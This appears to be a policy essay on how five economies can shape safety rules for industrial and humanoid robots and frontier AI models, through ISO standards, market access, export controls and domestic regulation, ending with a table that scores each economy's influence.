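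American federal proposals have focused on overriding state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for a proposal for a single federal framework. Congress has not passed one. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so a federal law that overrode state rules without replacing them would leave American developers with fewer obligations.

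### How ISO makes robot standards

Most of the detailed rules for factory robots come from ISO, a federation of national standards bodies whose technical committee ISO/TC 299 handles robotics. Any member country can propose a standard. A working group drafts it if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favor and enough of them offer experts. National bodies comment on the draft and vote on a later version, which passes if two-thirds of the participating countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

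China has the most robots, but it has only one vote on the committee, the same as each small European member. If 30 countries voted, eight could block a draft. EU members voting together might manage that, while China would need allies. Having many robots helps a country more at an earlier stage, in the working group, where someone has to supply the wording, measurements and accounts of failures.

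The limits on contact between people and robots came from experiments on volunteers. Researchers at the University of Mainz in Germany pressed an instrument against 100 people at 29 points on the body to find how much pressure caused pain. ISO used the results in a 2016 document on robots that work beside people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes that guidance. Germany thus gained influence by paying for an experiment, and a country with fewer robots could have done the same. ISO now has a working group on this kind of biomechanical data.

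ISO standards are voluntary until a law or contract relies on them. European standards bodies can adopt an ISO text, and the European Commission can then list it in the EU's official journal. Once it is listed, EU law presumes that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. World Trade Organization rules also push governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. An expert in an ISO working group can therefore affect machines in countries that have no experts in the group.

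For AI software, the connection to law is weaker. ISO has a standard for how organizations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and the US standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework for AI risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) warns that following either one doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act, because only European harmonized standards bring the presumption of conformity. It also finds that both documents and the Act only partly cover the risks of general-purpose models and agents.

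### Writing the standard for humanoids

Existing standards don't fully cover robots that balance on legs. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless factory trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in factories. Prather adds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a talk for the American standards body ASTM, that the older rules were written for static, isolated machines and don't account for how untrained people behave around a humanoid robot.

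The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, on legs or wheels. A working draft circulated for comment in June 2025, and by June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage. If the remaining rounds take about as long, publication would come in 2027 or 2028. DIN, Germany's standards body, also lists it as a planned European standard. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, so the experts are writing rules for machines already in use.

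The working group's meetings have been fairly small. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* describes one in Barcelona with 40 to 50 experts. In a group that size, a company that sends two well-prepared engineers can have considerable influence over the wording.

China is also writing its own standards. In early 2026 a committee under its industry ministry released a framework for humanoid robot standards, covering topics from parts and computing to safety and ethics. Executives from Unitree and AgiBot, the two largest makers, sit on the committee. The framework is only a plan for which standards to write, but those standards could spread abroad through exports of robots built to them and through drafts that Chinese experts submit to ISO.

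China's contribution of accident data is less certain. Suppose the roughly 2,900 humanoids that went to manufacturers in the first half of 2026 worked for a year without a serious accident. When no accidents occur in N robot-years, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate at no more than 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 2,900 robot-years, that limit is about one accident per 970 robots a year, so a factory with 1,000 humanoids could still average about one serious accident a year.

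China will have the best evidence on humanoids once many more of them are in factories, if its companies report accidents and its experts share the figures. For now, a country with fewer robots but thorough accident reporting may have more useful evidence. Germany, Japan and the United States have decades of experience with conventional robots.

Standards can also be too vague to constrain anyone. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) cites Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, who objects that the proposed revision of ISO 13482 sets no limits, test methods or enforcement. A government that needs a pass-or-fail test for home robots would have to write its own, and other governments might base theirs on the first one.

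### Withholding chips, models and parts

A supplier can also set terms by refusing to sell. The United States and its allies have cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions slowed Chinese developers, but they did little to change how those developers test their models, because China could not regain access by adopting safer practices. By contrast, a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have let foreign data centers buy large numbers of American chips if they met American security requirements. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before the main requirements took effect.

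Washington used a similar power over models in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of fears that users could get around the models' safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not practically enforce it user by user on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone on June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5.

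This was the Brussels effect, but the rule came from Washington. Separating the affected customers from the others cost too much, so a rule about some users became a rule for all. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they expected American law to be less strict than the EU's. They did not foresee that export controls could have the same result.

The shutdown was brief. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. For other governments, the order was mainly a warning. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said it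 showed the need for "technological sovereignty" and called for faster steps to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

A government gains less leverage from withholding an AI model when other countries have good alternatives. If the United States cut off access to its models, a foreign company able to run the best downloadable Chinese model would lose only about three months of progress. That loss would matter little for most office work, but it would be serious for a team defending computer systems against attackers with newer models.

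China's government may soon control part of that alternative. On October 16, 2026, it proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ban would cover AI agents for defense and critical infrastructure, and core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. Exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could need approval. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

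The draft leaves large gaps. It would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not using one in China over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. Models that foreign firms have already downloaded would therefore remain available, but future ones might not. The commerce ministry says one aim is to keep AI under human control. It also describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

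Japan and Europe could withhold chipmaking machines and precision robot parts. The Netherlands, home of ASML, could in principle delay every new generation of AI chips. In practice, Japan and the Netherlands have aligned their export controls on chipmaking equipment with those of the United States for security reasons, and have not attached conditions on AI safety. Withholding robot parts would be riskier for Japan, because China also makes them and would have a strong reason to make more.

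### Regulating the labs at home

A government can inspect AI labs based in its country, question their staff and stop a model before release, while a foreign regulator usually sees only the finished product. This difference is large for frontier models because a lab can use a dangerous model internally before any customer in Europe has access to it. Changes made during training also affect users in every country, whereas a filter on a European website affects only Europeans.

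The United States is in the strongest position to influence safety rules, but it uses that position irregularly. The June order took effect within days and was not based on any published safety test, which left developers and other governments without a written rule to prepare for or copy. Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reports that the White House was also pushing for limits on OpenAI's newest models.

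China regulates its own developers more systematically. Companies must pass a security review before offering a generative AI service to the public, though the review mostly covers political content rather than the dangers that worry frontier-safety researchers. Chan reports that China and the United States have also made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. If it works, these two countries, which have the leading labs, will learn about such incidents first, and other countries will depend on what they choose to share.

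The EU relies instead on access to its market. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to American developers, and Nagrath (2026), writing for ITIF in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, complains that they impose large costs on American firms. But members of the European Parliament who doubt the EU's influence point out that most leading developers are elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). After the June shutdown, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*. New offices or data centers in Europe would give European officials more access, but the United States would keep its power over Anthropic as long as the company remained American.

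### Scoring the five economies

The scores below are judgments on a scale from 0 (almost no influence abroad) to 3 (enough to change what most of the world's firms do). They measure influence that a government has or could readily use, whether or not it uses that influence for safety. The last column covers a home state's power over its own robot makers or AI labs.

**Factory safety**

| Economy | Market access | Technical standards | Withholding | Regulating at home |
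|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| EU | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

**Frontier-model safety**

| Economy | Market access | Technical standards | Withholding | Regulating at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| EU | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
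| Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up a row would be misleading, because one strong power can be enough for a country to influence the rules. The United States could impose a test on most frontier models without help from ISO or the EU. No economy has comparable power over factory robots. Even Japan, the dominant robot maker, would lose sales to Chinese and European makers if its rule were stricter than everyone else's.

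China and the EU score the same on market access for robots. China has by far the larger market, while the EU has strict law and a procedure for turning international standards into legal requirements. The United States scores only 1 because its recent ban on new foreign humanoids doesn't specify what would make one acceptable, so foreign manufacturers have no reason to change what they sell elsewhere.

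American control over AI models affects factories a little, because some AI-run robots use American models. If Google changed how a Gemini robotics model responds to dangerous instructions, the change would affect every robot running it. But the robot maker, the installer and the local inspector, not the model supplier, still decide where the safety fence goes and how fast the robot's arm may move.

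### Do heavy users write the rules?

Making robots seems to give a country more influence over safety rules than using them, although the two often go together. South Korea has more robots per worker than any other country but only modest influence over robot standards. Japan and Germany probably have more influence because they also make robots. Early and widespread use may still help, because a country's engineers find problems first, its regulators learn what is practical, and manufacturers design for their biggest customers. China's work on humanoids fits this explanation.

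For AI software the pattern is almost the reverse. American workers use AI more than European ones, but the EU has written the most detailed law. The comparison is a weak test because strict rules may also reduce use. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports one such finding.

According to the opposing view, governments that depend on AI become reluctant to restrict it, because a rule that interrupts a system many firms rely on has immediate costs and organized opponents. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks in the EU welcomed the postponement of the high-risk rules. Legislators presented the changes as protecting competitiveness, but Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mostly bought time and left the Act's excessive demands in place.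 Missing standards may also explain the delay, since firms can't easily comply with incomplete requirements.

A restriction is more disruptive when it takes away something people already use. Based on the time savings workers report, if AI were switched off for a month, the average worker would lose about 3.7 hours in the United States and 2.2 in Europe. If a new model would save 10% more time than the old one, the average American worker would lose only about 22 minutes from a month's delay. This estimate leaves out uses the old model couldn't handle, but it suggests that even a country dependent on AI could test new models before release without losing much time.

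American decisions in 2026 fit this distinction. The government's block on Fable 5 cut off customers around the world, and the government lifted it within three weeks. Its ban on foreign humanoids has lasted. That ban covers only new models and leaves existing machines in place, and few American factories had humanoids when it began. The same ban would meet far more resistance in ten years if thousands of plants then needed parts and repairs for Chinese machines.

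Governments have the most freedom to set safety rules before a technology spreads, but that is also when they have the fewest accidents to learn from. A country with few humanoid robots can easily adopt a strict standard, but its small market gives manufacturers little reason to follow it elsewhere. China has the market and the manufacturers for humanoids and will soon have the data, but its government also wants them in factories quickly. Whether China adopts a strict or a permissive national standard will probably affect more humanoids than any foreign law, at least until ISO publishes its own standard.
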